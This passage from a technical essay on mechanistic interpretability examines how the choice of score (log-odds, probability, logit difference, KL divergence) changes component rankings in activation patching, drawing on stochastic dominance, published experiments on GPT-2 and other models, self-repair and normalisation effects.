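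The order therefore depends only on the two lists of patched values. For any level t, let F_A(t) be the share of prompts on which a(i) is at or below t, and define F_B(t) in the same way for B. Plotted against t, each is a cumulative curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A first-order stochastically dominates B if

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t.

In other words, whatever level we choose, patching A leaves no more prompts at or below it than patching B does.

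The term "stochastic dominance" comes from economics, where it describes gambles that anyone who prefers more money to less would choose. According to a theorem in MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance*, one distribution dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high under every nondecreasing function. So if component A's patched values dominate component B's, A ranks at least as high as B on every increasing scale. Otherwise, some increasing scale ranks B above A.

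We can prove that dominance is enough by sorting each list of patched values from lowest to highest. A dominates B exactly when every entry in A's sorted list is at least as high as the entry in the same place in B's, which is one of the standard forms of the definition in *Stochastic order characterization of uniform integrability and tightness* (2011). Because f is increasing, applying it to every entry preserves this ordering, so the average of f over A's list is at least as high as the average over B's. Sorting separates the values from their prompts, but it doesn't change either average.

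To prove that dominance is necessary, suppose it fails, so that F_A(t) is greater than F_B(t) at some level t. Take a scale that gives every prompt above t a score of 1 and every other prompt a score of 0. A's average is 1 − F_A(t), which is lower than B's average of 1 − F_B(t), so B ranks above A. This scale is flat on both sides of t, but a sufficiently steep S-shaped curve centred just above t rises everywhere and gives the same order. Such a curve is the probability scale, shifted and made steeper.

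The averages can tie if the two sorted lists are identical. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) notes in its background section that if A dominates and the lists differ anywhere, A's average is strictly higher on every strictly increasing scale.

### Applying the test

In the example with one undecided and one confident prompt, noising head A leaves log-odds of −1 and 6, and noising head B leaves 0 and 3. These are the cumulative curves:

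| Level t | F_A(t) | F_B(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0 | 0 |
| From −1 to just under 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From 0 to just under 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| From 3 to just under 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 and above | 1 | 1 |

A's curve is above B's at low levels and below it at high levels, so neither head dominates. There must therefore be increasing scales that rank the two heads in opposite orders, as log-odds and probability do here.

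Now suppose that noising head B lowers l by 7.5 on the confident prompt instead of 3. Sorted from lowest to highest, the values of l are −1 and 6 when A is noised, and −1.5 and 0 when B is noised. A's values are higher in both positions, so B is the more damaging head on every increasing scale, even though noising it still does no damage on the undecided prompt.

The guarantee applies only to exact effects. On the probability scale, attribution patching would estimate average effects of −0.125 for A and −0.009 for B, while the true effects are −0.116 and −0.408. The estimate reverses the ranking because the probability scale is so flat at the confident prompt's baseline.

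If two components' curves cross, some increasing scale would reverse their order, but it may be one that nobody uses. In the example where both prompts start at l = 0, suppose that noising head D lowers l by 5 on one prompt instead of 2.5. D's values are then −5 and 0, against −1 and −1 for C, so the curves still cross. But noising D now does more damage than noising C in log-odds, log-probability and probability. Reversing the order would take a scale such as the number of prompts on which the answer has a probability above 40%, which falls by two for C and by one for D.

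A weaker condition is enough for log-odds and log-probability to agree. MIT's notes also cover second-order dominance, which guarantees a higher average on increasing scales that are concave, meaning that they never get steeper as l rises. Log-odds is a straight line in l and log-probability flattens out, so both qualify. Probability doesn't, because it gets steeper before it flattens. With equally long lists, we can check for second-order dominance by sorting each list from lowest to highest and comparing running totals. In the original version of the example, the running totals are −1 and −2 for C, and −2.5 and −2.5 for D. C's are higher at each step, so D must be more damaging in both log-odds and log-probability. The guarantee doesn't cover probability, which ranks the two components differently in this example.

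### How often dominance fails

Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, apply the first-order condition to surveys in which people say whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The answers rank people but don't fix the distances between them, which leaves many equally valid ways to turn happiness into numbers. In one made-up example, 28% of group B are very happy and 19% are not too happy, compared with 20% for each answer in group A. If happiness follows a bell curve in both groups, B has the higher average but also the wider spread. The cumulative curves therefore cross, at the 13th percentile, so A has the higher average on some other scale.

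Bond and Lang prove that the cumulative curves of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross. If patched log-odds over many prompts behaved roughly the same way, almost no pair of components would pass the test in full. But the crossing can be too far out to matter. Suppose one component's patched values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.2. Their cumulative curves cross at l = 12, five standard deviations above both means, where a set of 500 prompts will almost certainly have no data. The sorted lists might still cross near one end by chance, but I don't think that would be much reason to distrust the ranking.

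Interpretability researchers are also better placed than happiness researchers, because they can measure l exactly and have only a few scales to choose from.

### Scores outside the test

The test doesn't cover absolute values, because the size of a change depends on both where it started and where it ended, so the baseline no longer cancels. The same problem arises if a researcher divides each prompt's effect by its own gap between the clean and corrupted runs before averaging, since prompts with small gaps then get extra weight.

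The test does not apply to KL divergence from the baseline, because KL divergence grows whether l rises or falls and also responds to changes that don't affect l. A head that moves probability from "the" to "them" doesn't change the log-odds of "Mary", but its KL divergence is above zero.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John", d, needs a separate test. The same proof works with d in place of l, and it covers every score that rises with d, such as Mary's share of the two names' combined probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Passing the test for d does not guarantee anything about l, because the name booster raises l more than the John suppressor does, but the John suppressor raises d more.

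## Experiments that changed only the scale

Most of the ranking changes described so far come from made-up numbers. A researcher can test whether they happen in real models by keeping the model, prompts and patched activations fixed and computing scores on two scales from the same outputs. This takes almost no extra compute, because most of the compute goes into running the model.

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran experiments that changed only the scale, as part of what they describe as the first systematic study of how choices like this affect activation patching. They also varied how they corrupted the prompts.

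### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". According to an earlier hypothesis, models recall such facts in MLP layers at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the first prompt). Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP outputs at every token position, five neighbouring layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then compared the total for the last subject token with that for the subject's middle tokens.

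They corrupted the prompts in two ways. Token replacement swaps the subject for the one in the paired prompt. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the vectors that encode the subject's tokens. The table gives the last token's effects divided by the middle tokens' effects.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

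With Gaussian noise, the last token ranks first when measured in probability but second when measured in logit difference. With token replacement, it ranks first on both scales, but by a much smaller margin in logit difference. The last token also looked more important in probability than in logit difference with other numbers of neighbouring layers, and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. A researcher who used only probability would therefore find much stronger support for the hypothesis.

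Zhang and Nanda don't explain the gap, and there are at least two possible causes. One is the curvature of the probability scale. In a denoising experiment the answer starts out unlikely, and there the scale gives more weight to a few large effects than to many small ones. Suppose the baseline log-odds are −4, one patch raises them by 3, and five other patches raise them by 1 each. The five patches have a larger total effect than the single patch in log-odds (5 against 3) but a smaller one in probability (0.15 against 0.25). This could produce the ratios in the table if the last token's effects are concentrated in fewer layers.

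The other possible cause is the rival token, here the answer to the paired prompt. Like the name booster, a patch that makes every city more likely raises the probability of "Paris" without changing its lead over "Kyoto". The experiment changes only the score, but going from probability to logit difference changes both the curvature and the comparison. Log-odds would help separate the two explanations because it doesn't saturate and it compares the answer with all other tokens. If the ratio in log-odds were close to the one in logit difference, curvature would be the more likely cause.

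### A floor under harmful heads

The cause is much clearer in Zhang and Nanda's experiment on the John and Mary task. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small over 500 prompts, and for the corrupted run they replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name. The model's two negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with logit difference and with KL divergence, but only 10.7 with probability.

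In the corrupted run, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03. Since a probability can't be negative, no head could have an average effect below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cut-off, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. A harmful head therefore had to remove about 90% of the answer's remaining probability to be detected. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, so it removed about 73% and was not detected.

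Helpful heads had a much easier cut-off to pass. Their cut-off was 0.033, so a helpful head passed if it raised the answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.063. If we treat these averages as a single prompt, a helpful head needed to raise the log-odds by 0.78, while a harmful head needed to lower them by 2.33. Head 11.10 lowered them by about 1.3, which was too little to pass, but a helpful head with an effect of that size would have passed easily.

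The number of harmful heads that Zhang and Nanda could detect in probability fell with the baseline:

| Corruption | Average baseline probability of the answer | Harmful heads detected in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the second subject | 0.13 | 2 of 2 |
| Second subject swapped for the other name | 0.03 | 1 of 2 |
| All three names replaced with unrelated ones | 0.0005 | 0 of 2 |

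With logit difference, they detected both heads in all three cases. This isn't a perfect test of the floor, because the type of corruption changes along with the baseline. But the floor follows from arithmetic, since no head can lower a baseline probability of 0.0005 by more than that amount.

Noising should avoid the floor because the answer has an average probability of 0.48 in the clean run, which leaves plenty of room for it to rise when a researcher noises a harmful head. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to future work.

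### Heads near the cut-off

The floor doesn't account for every head that Zhang and Nanda missed with probability. They ran similar tests on two other tasks. In one, a small attention-only model fills in the name of a function's argument in Python documentation. In the other, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. The table counts the heads that they detected on each scale with token replacement. (For the Python task, it counts each head separately at each token position.)

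| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, second subject swapped | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| John and Mary, first subject and answer replaced | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Python documentation | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Later year | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Every head on the list for probability is also on the list for logit difference. The same is true of KL divergence, except for one head on the year task that looks harmful in KL divergence but doesn't reach the cut-off in logit difference.

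The second row has the largest gap. With logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected all three main name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, and both negative name movers. With probability, they detected only one name mover, head 9.9. The floor can't have hidden the other two main name movers, because these heads raise the answer's probability. More likely, the probability scale exaggerated the effect of the strongest head, which increased the standard deviation and moved the cut-off beyond the effects of the weaker two. In that case, the three heads could still have the same order on both scales. With KL divergence, Zhang and Nanda detected all three main name movers but neither negative one, and they don't say why.

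These counts are therefore better evidence about cut-offs than about rankings. Zhang and Nanda list the heads that passed but don't report how well the full rankings agree. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, although every head they detected in the first row belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

On the year task with Gaussian noise, head 6.1 looks harmful in logit difference but helpful in probability and KL divergence. A difference in sign would be the most serious kind of disagreement between scales, but the evidence for this one is weak. Zhang and Nanda describe the Gaussian noise results on this task as extremely noisy, and the probability and logit scores also weight the years differently. The probability score sums the probabilities of all the later years, so it mostly reflects the likely ones. The logit score sums the logits of the later years and subtracts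 those of the earlier years, so a very unlikely year counts as much as a likely one.

Zhang and Nanda also tried a relative scale, which an earlier study of arithmetic had used. This scale divides the change in the right answer's probability by its baseline probability, does something similar for the wrong answer, and averages the two. If a patch raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the relative change is 9, while the ordinary change is 0.009. In GPT-J with token replacement, the relative scale produced an extremely sharp peak across the MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda traced the peak to the tiny baseline probabilities in the denominator, which magnify the differences between layers.

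### Raw logits in multiple-choice questions

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions, and plotted logits and probabilities side by side. It used three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families. Most of the plotted logits are raw, without a competing answer's logit subtracted.

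The researchers used activation patching on whole layers. For example, they copied the state of the residual stream at the last token of a prompt whose right answer was B into a prompt that asked the same question with the options rearranged so that the right answer was A. In Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 24 had the key effect on which letter the model chose.

They also used vocabulary projection, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. This method doesn't intervene on the model, so it shows what a layer writes but not what the layer causes. In Olmo, layers 26 and 29 most increased both the logit and the probability of the chosen letter. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens but had no effect on the probabilities. Ranking by raw logits can therefore credit a layer for a change that doesn't affect the output.

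A similar disagreement appeared inside layer 29, where the attention output and the MLP output both greatly raised the logits of the answer letters. The attention output favoured the correct letter. The MLP, like the hypothetical name booster, raised all four logits by about the same amount, so its logit difference was close to zero.

The choice of scale mattered less for individual attention heads. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the heads that contributed most to the letters' logits overall were generally also the ones that favoured one letter over another.

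### Flipped answers

A cruder score records only whether a patch changes the model's answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) introduces activation patching with an example of such a change, from "Rome" to "Paris".

Counting flipped answers, like measuring accuracy, misses even a large shift that leaves the top answer the same. Suppose the original answer leads its rival by 3.56 logits on every prompt. A patch that lowers the lead by 3 removes 84% of it and flips no answers, while a patch that lowers it by 4 flips every answer. The two patches have similar effects on the logit difference but get opposite scores when flipped answers are counted. The contrast would be less stark on real prompts, where the leads vary.

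Even if both scores are high, the component may not do what it seems to do. Makelov and colleagues studied patches that replace an activation's value only along a single direction. Suppose the activations for two prompts differ by d along one direction, which doesn't influence the output, and are equal along a second direction, which does influence it. Patching along the diagonal between these directions moves the activation by d/2 along each. The output can then change as if the patch had transferred the relevant information, even though the model doesn't normally use the second direction to tell the prompts apart.

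On the John and Mary task and in factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found patches that changed the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Changing the scale wouldn't expose this problem, because the change in the output is real and only the explanation is wrong. Agreement between scales is therefore weak evidence that a patch has found the model's normal mechanism.

### Two comparisons from 2026

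*Weight Patching* uses pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. The method copies one component's weights from the trained model into the base model, and a companion experiment copies activations instead. For components in the later layers, the study compares two scores. One is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The other is the similarity between the final layer's residual stream and a direction that represents the instruction.

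In Llama-3.1-8B, KL divergence and a score that measures an internal vector gave nearly identical heatmaps of component importance on one task. This is a good sign for KL divergence, but it helps little in choosing between probability and logits, because the second score measures the vector from which the model computes its logits, not the output itself. Heatmaps can also look alike when many components with similar scores have swapped places in the ranking.

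The choice of intervention made a much bigger difference than the choice of scale. On a task that asks for answers in capital letters, the highest scores went mostly to attention heads in the middle layers when the researchers copied activations, and to neurons in the early layers when they copied weights. Both experiments used the same scoring method.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) report a figure for the overlap between two scores. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32 arithmetic word problems. The model reasoned step by step in writing before answering in the clean run, and answered immediately in the corrupted run. They took each head's output at every token of the reasoning and patched it into the corrupted run at the point where the model gives its answer.

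They scored each patch in two ways:

- Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL divergence with a maximum of 0.693. It measured how far the whole patched distribution was from the clean one.
- The recovered margin is based on the right answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. It measured how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted margins the patch recovered.

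For each problem, Dura and colleagues grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the top three heads for each group, and merged them into one set. The sets for the two scores had an average overlap of 56.4%, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two sets combined. This figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because two sets of 12 heads that share nine have an overlap of only 60%. The larger set contained 78.7% of the heads in the smaller one. Overlap was higher for layers than for heads, at 69.9%.

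Dura and colleagues also kept the recovered margin as the score but took the activations from a different word problem. The new sets overlapped with the old ones by 44.2%, compared with 56.4% between the two scores, so the choice of source problem changed the selection more than the choice of score did. When they patched in random activations, the overlap between the two scores was 7.5%. The scores may agree mainly when there is a real signal to find, although separate random draws could also explain part of the drop.

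This is a fairly clean comparison, because both scores come from the same kind of patch on the same problems. Averaging over prompts can't explain the disagreement, since each problem has its own set of heads. But the two scores differ in several ways. One covers the whole vocabulary and the other only two tokens, and the rival token in the margin can change between patches.

The two scores selected different heads, but ablating either set had a similar effect. With step-by-step reasoning, the model solved 21 of the 32 problems before ablation. It solved none after Dura and colleagues zero-ablated the heads chosen by Jensen-Shannon divergence, two after they ablated those chosen by recovered margin, and 12 after they ablated randomly chosen heads. A difference of two problems is too small to show that either score is better.

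Dura and colleagues also report the answer's raw logit and its probability before and after they patched all the selected heads together. On one problem, the logit fell from 22.61 to 19.05 while the probability rose from 80.6% to 98.8%. The log-odds rose by about 3, so the combined logit of all the other tokens must have fallen by about 6.5. On another problem, the logit rose from 22.35 to 22.70 while the probability fell from 31.7% to 29.0%. The change in a raw logit can therefore have the wrong sign even when the effect is large.

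### What the disagreements share

Some components are detected on every scale. On the John and Mary task with the second subject corrupted, Zhang and Nanda detected heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7 on all three scales and with both types of corruption. The same is true of 7.10 and 9.1 on the year task, and of 3.0 and 3.6 in the Python model. The choice of scale therefore matters less to a researcher who wants only a few of the strongest heads than to one who wants a complete circuit.

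The scales disagree most clearly about components that make an already unlikely answer even less likely, or that move several tokens' logits together. Both kinds of disagreement follow from the algebra. Others involve heads near a cut-off, which can drop out of a list even if the order stays the same. The reversal in GPT-2 XL is harder to dismiss because it concerns the token position central to the original hypothesis.

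The direct evidence is limited. Zhang and Nanda's comparison is the broadest, but it covers only denoising and models of up to 6 billion parameters. The overlap of 56.4% comes from one small model and 32 problems. None of the comparisons includes log-odds, so they can't separate the effect of saturation from the effect of choosing a rival token. The researchers could add log-odds without new runs if they saved the answer's probability for each prompt and patch.

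## The case for logits and its limits

When the scales disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most. They argue that logits are close to the sum of the components' outputs, and that subtracting one token's logit from another's filters out components that don't affect the choice between them.

### Adding up contributions

Each component's output adds to the logits, so a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the John and Mary sentence, where John is the repeated name, this component increases the logit difference between Mary and John by 1, whatever the other components do. Its effect on Mary's probability depends on the starting probability, because probability saturates near 0 and 1.

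Researchers can also use direct logit attribution to split a logit difference among the components without running the model again. Suppose the final residual stream has two dimensions, and only the first separates "Mary" from "John". The final normalisation divides the stream by its length, and the unembedding then multiplies the first coordinate by 5 to give the logit difference.

| Component | Vector it adds | Contribution to the logit difference |
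|---|---|---|
| Head A | (2, 2) | 5 × 2 / 10 = 1.0 |
| Head B | (1, −1) | 5 × 1 / 10 = 0.5 |
| Everything else | (3, 7) | 5 × 3 / 10 = 1.5 |
| Whole stream (length 10) | (6, 8) | 5 × 6 / 10 = 3.0 |

The three contributions add up to exactly 3.0. With only two tokens, a logit lead of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 95%, but we can't divide the 45 percentage points above an even chance as simply, because each component's share would depend on the order in which we added the components.

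Zhang and Nanda also make the argument from specificity. A head that boosts all names equally does not change Logit(Mary) − Logit(John), so a researcher can exclude its influence without knowing the head exists.

### What normalisation does to the sum

Direct logit attribution keeps the divisor at 10. When a researcher removes a head and runs the rest of the model, the length of the stream changes, and so does the divisor.

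| Head removed | Remaining stream | New length | New logit difference | Actual change | Change predicted by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 6) | 7.21 | 2.77 | −0.23 | −1.0 |
| B | (5, 9) | 10.30 | 2.43 | −0.57 | −0.5 |

Attribution ranks head A first, but removing head B does more damage. Head A's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and normalization then magnifies everything that remains. Removing head B lengthens the stream and so shrinks what remains, because head B's output points partly against the rest.

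Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive a formula for this when the head is in the last layer and nothing else responds:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

S and S′ are the divisors before and after the change. The same formula works for a logit difference. For head A, S/S′ is 1.387, so the change is 0.387 × 3.0 − 1.387 × 1.0, or −0.23.

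Real heads make up a much smaller part of the stream than these two do, but the effect isn't negligible. Rushing and Nanda studied a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing its output with what it produced on unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91% of those tokens, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. Across several models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution. They treat this as a rough guide because some raw percentages were so extreme that they had to cap them all between 0 and 100%.

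Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small by comparing it with the exact result of subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). When they fine-tuned the model to normalise with a fixed divisor, the error fell to zero. Attribution patching didn't improve, which suggests that its errors come mostly from other parts of the network.

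Both of these estimates are for the right token's own logit, and they probably overstate the problem for logit difference. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it changes a small gap less than a large logit. In the TransformerLens example, a factor of 1.02 would add 0.36 to Mary's logit of 18.09, but only 0.05 to Mary's lead of 2.74 over John.

Even so, normalisation weakens both of Heimersheim and Nanda's arguments. Some neurons seem to multiply logit differences by a given factor, which Heimersheim and Nanda say a component can't easily do. GPT-2 medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which have large output weights and affect all logits about equally. Direct logit attribution would assign them almost no effect on a logit difference. Yet when Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated the three strongest ones, the original model's loss rose each time. Ablating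 them made no difference in the version with a fixed divisor, so they must work by changing the divisor.

Removing a head that boosts all names equally can still change the logit difference. In the two-dimensional example, suppose one of the heads in "everything else" adds (0, 2). It contributes nothing directly to the logit difference, but removing it shortens the stream and raises Mary's lead from 3.0 to 3.54.

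### When later components respond

Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect, which is the change in the model's output when that component changes and all the others keep their original outputs. Patching and ablation normally measure the total effect, which includes the responses of later components. Direct effects on logits are additive if normalisation is ignored, but total effects often aren't.

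Rushing and Nanda describe a simple case in which an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds to this signal by subtracting 0.7. If the early component is missing, the later one subtracts nothing.

| Removed | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early component | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Later component | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Both | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The separate direct effects add up to the joint effect of −0.3, but the separate total effects add up to +0.4, which has the wrong sign. The early component has the larger direct effect, while the later one has the larger total effect. These effects are all measured in logits already, so a better scale wouldn't help.

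Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. The two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers.

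McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Total effects can be far from additive, as the John and Mary task shows. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, and the logit difference, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. When they also ablated the eight backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

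Self-repair can change a ranking because it reduces some components' measured effects by a larger share than others'. Rushing and Nanda found that this share varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes self-repair even exceeded the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They are still not very worried about its consequences for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and usually stand out even after losing most of their measured effect. Researchers might still wrongly include or leave out components near the cut-off.

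Self-repair also varies with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name and accounted for the resulting change in logit difference. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up 0.97 logits:

- 0.51 came from the other heads and MLP layers, which on balance contributed more.
- 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. They had less to suppress.
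- The remaining 0.14 came from normalisation.

They then compared Pythia models after removing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 logits. The logit difference rose by 0.05 in the 410-million-parameter model and fell by 0.38 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The heads would look useless in the small model and important in the large one if judged by total effect alone.

The name "self-repair" may be misleading. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that some components always push against a signal in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal just removes this opposition rather than triggering a repair. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict, and the researchers set that signal to different strengths. Of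 81 later directions in the models' weights, 68 responded, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted to three strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits and replaced a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

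Heimersheim and Nanda allow an exception to their argument when a component's output depends on the logit difference it receives. Work on self-repair suggests that this exception is common. But the exception doesn't favour probability, because later components respond in the same way whichever scale the researcher uses. If their response is proportional to the signal, that proportion stays constant when measured in logits but varies with the baseline when measured in probability.

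### Credit for damage

Logit difference also has a weakness that probability and log-probability don't share. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted run favours the wrong name. A patch that merely damages the model can flatten its output, which reduces the wrong name's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this looks like progress towards the right answer.

Suppose a patch in the TransformerLens experiment damages the model so badly that all tokens get the same logit. The logit difference rises from −3.55 to zero, halfway to its clean value, so the patch appears to recover 50% of the gap. A patch that only halves all the differences between logits would appear to recover 25%.

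Probability gives the opposite result. If "Mary" starts at 4.5% in the corrupted run, making all of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equally likely lowers its probability to 0.002% and its log-probability by 7.7. A researcher can therefore catch this false positive by checking whether the right answer's log-probability rose along with the logit difference. Noising doesn't have this problem because it starts from a run that favours the right name, so a flatter output lowers the score on all three scales.

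### The zero point and the rival

Using only the right answer's logit would avoid having to choose a rival answer, but a single logit has no natural zero. This is why the layer in Olmo that raised every token's logit could look important without changing the output. The usual solution is to centre the logits by subtracting their average over the whole vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda did.

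Centring removes shifts common to all tokens, but most of the tokens in the average have almost no chance of coming next. If a component lowers the logits of half the vocabulary by 2, and those tokens were already very unlikely, the average falls by 1. The centred logit for "Mary" then rises by 1, even though the probability of "Mary" has hardly changed. Heimersheim and Nanda call the single logit "somewhat unprincipled", but find it tends to work in practice, often matching log-probability without saturating.

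Logit difference avoids this problem because it is zero when the two tokens are equally likely. But its ranking depends on which incorrect token the researcher compares with the correct one. On the John and Mary task, the other name is an obvious choice. A factual prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has dozens of possible incorrect tokens, and researchers often use the one that correctly completes the corrupted prompt.

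### Dividing up a probability instead

Some researchers do want to explain a probability. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect when a model that answers from retrieved documents contradicts them. It divides the probability of each token in the answer among seven sources, including the documents, the user's question, the MLP layers and the final normalisation.

It first applies the unembedding and softmax to the residual stream before and after each attention or MLP layer, and attributes the change in the token's probability to that layer. Each change starts where the previous one ended, so the changes add up exactly to the final probability once the initial embedding and the final normalisation are included as separate terms. The probabilities between layers are computed without normalisation, so the normalisation term is the difference between the last of these and the model's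 actual output probability.

Layers' shares of a change in probability can add up exactly to the total without being a fair measure of importance. Suppose two successive layers each raise a token's log-odds by 2, starting from −4. The first raises the token's probability from 1.8% to 11.9%, and the second from 11.9% to 50%. Measured in probability, the second layer gets almost four times as much credit for the same increase in log-odds.

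The method then uses logits to divide an attention layer's share among its heads:

head's share = layer's change in probability × exp(Δz(h)) / Σ exp(Δz(j))

Δz(h) is what head h adds to the token's logit, and the sum runs over all heads in the layer. The table applies this rule to two made-up layers with three heads each.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit contributions in a layer that raises probability by 0.20 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
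| Shares of the rise | +0.169 | +0.023 | +0.008 |
| Logit contributions in a layer that lowers probability by 0.20 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Shares of the fall | −0.169 | −0.023 | −0.008 |

In the first layer, head 3 gets positive credit although it worked against the token. The attribution is worse in the second layer, where head 1, the only head that supported the token, is assigned 84% of the fall, while the head that opposed it most strongly is assigned 4%.

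Lu and colleagues justify the rule with a linear approximation, in which a head's effect on probability is roughly p(1 − p) × Δz(h). This approximation would support shares proportional to Δz(h), which would have the right signs in both layers, but they reject such shares because they become unstable when the heads' contributions nearly cancel. The exponential rule is stable, but it gives every head's share the sign of the layer's total. It also uses only the token's own logit, so a head that raises all logits equally can get a large share without changing any probability.

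The shares are still useful for detecting errors. Lu and colleagues averaged them by part of speech and trained a classifier on the results. For answers from Mistral-7B, the classifier reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the next-best method they tested. But a classifier can learn from any consistent pattern, even if the credit assigned to the components is wrong. In Llama2-7B, a large share for normalisation on numerals indicated an unsupported answer, while in Llama2-13B it indicated a supported one. The method accounts for the whole probability, which logits can't do, but the original logit contributions are a better basis for ranking heads than the shares derived from them.

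## KL divergence as a score

KL divergence scores a component by comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after a change to that component. It therefore doesn't require the researcher to choose an answer token, as probability and logits do, or a rival token as well, as logit difference does.

### What it counts

With P as the clean distribution and Q as the patched one,

KL = Σ P(i) × [log P(i) − log Q(i)].

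The bracketed term is the fall in token i's log-probability. KL is therefore the average fall over all tokens, weighted by each token's clean probability. Tokens that gain probability reduce the total.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and the answer is "Mary". Noising head A swaps the probabilities of "the" and "them", while noising head B halves the probability of "Mary" and redistributes the other half among the remaining tokens in proportion to their original probabilities.

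| Token | Clean | Head A noised | Head B noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| them | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.075 |
| John | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| KL from clean | | 0.728 | 0.144 |

Head A has no effect on Mary's probability, log-probability or log-odds, or on Mary's lead over John, but its KL divergence is five times that of head B.

The score splits exactly into two parts. If p is the answer's probability before the change and q its probability after,

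KL = [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + (1 − p) × KL(rest).

KL(rest) is the divergence between the two distributions over the other tokens, each rescaled to sum to 1. Head B's score comes entirely from the part in square brackets, and head A's comes entirely from changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

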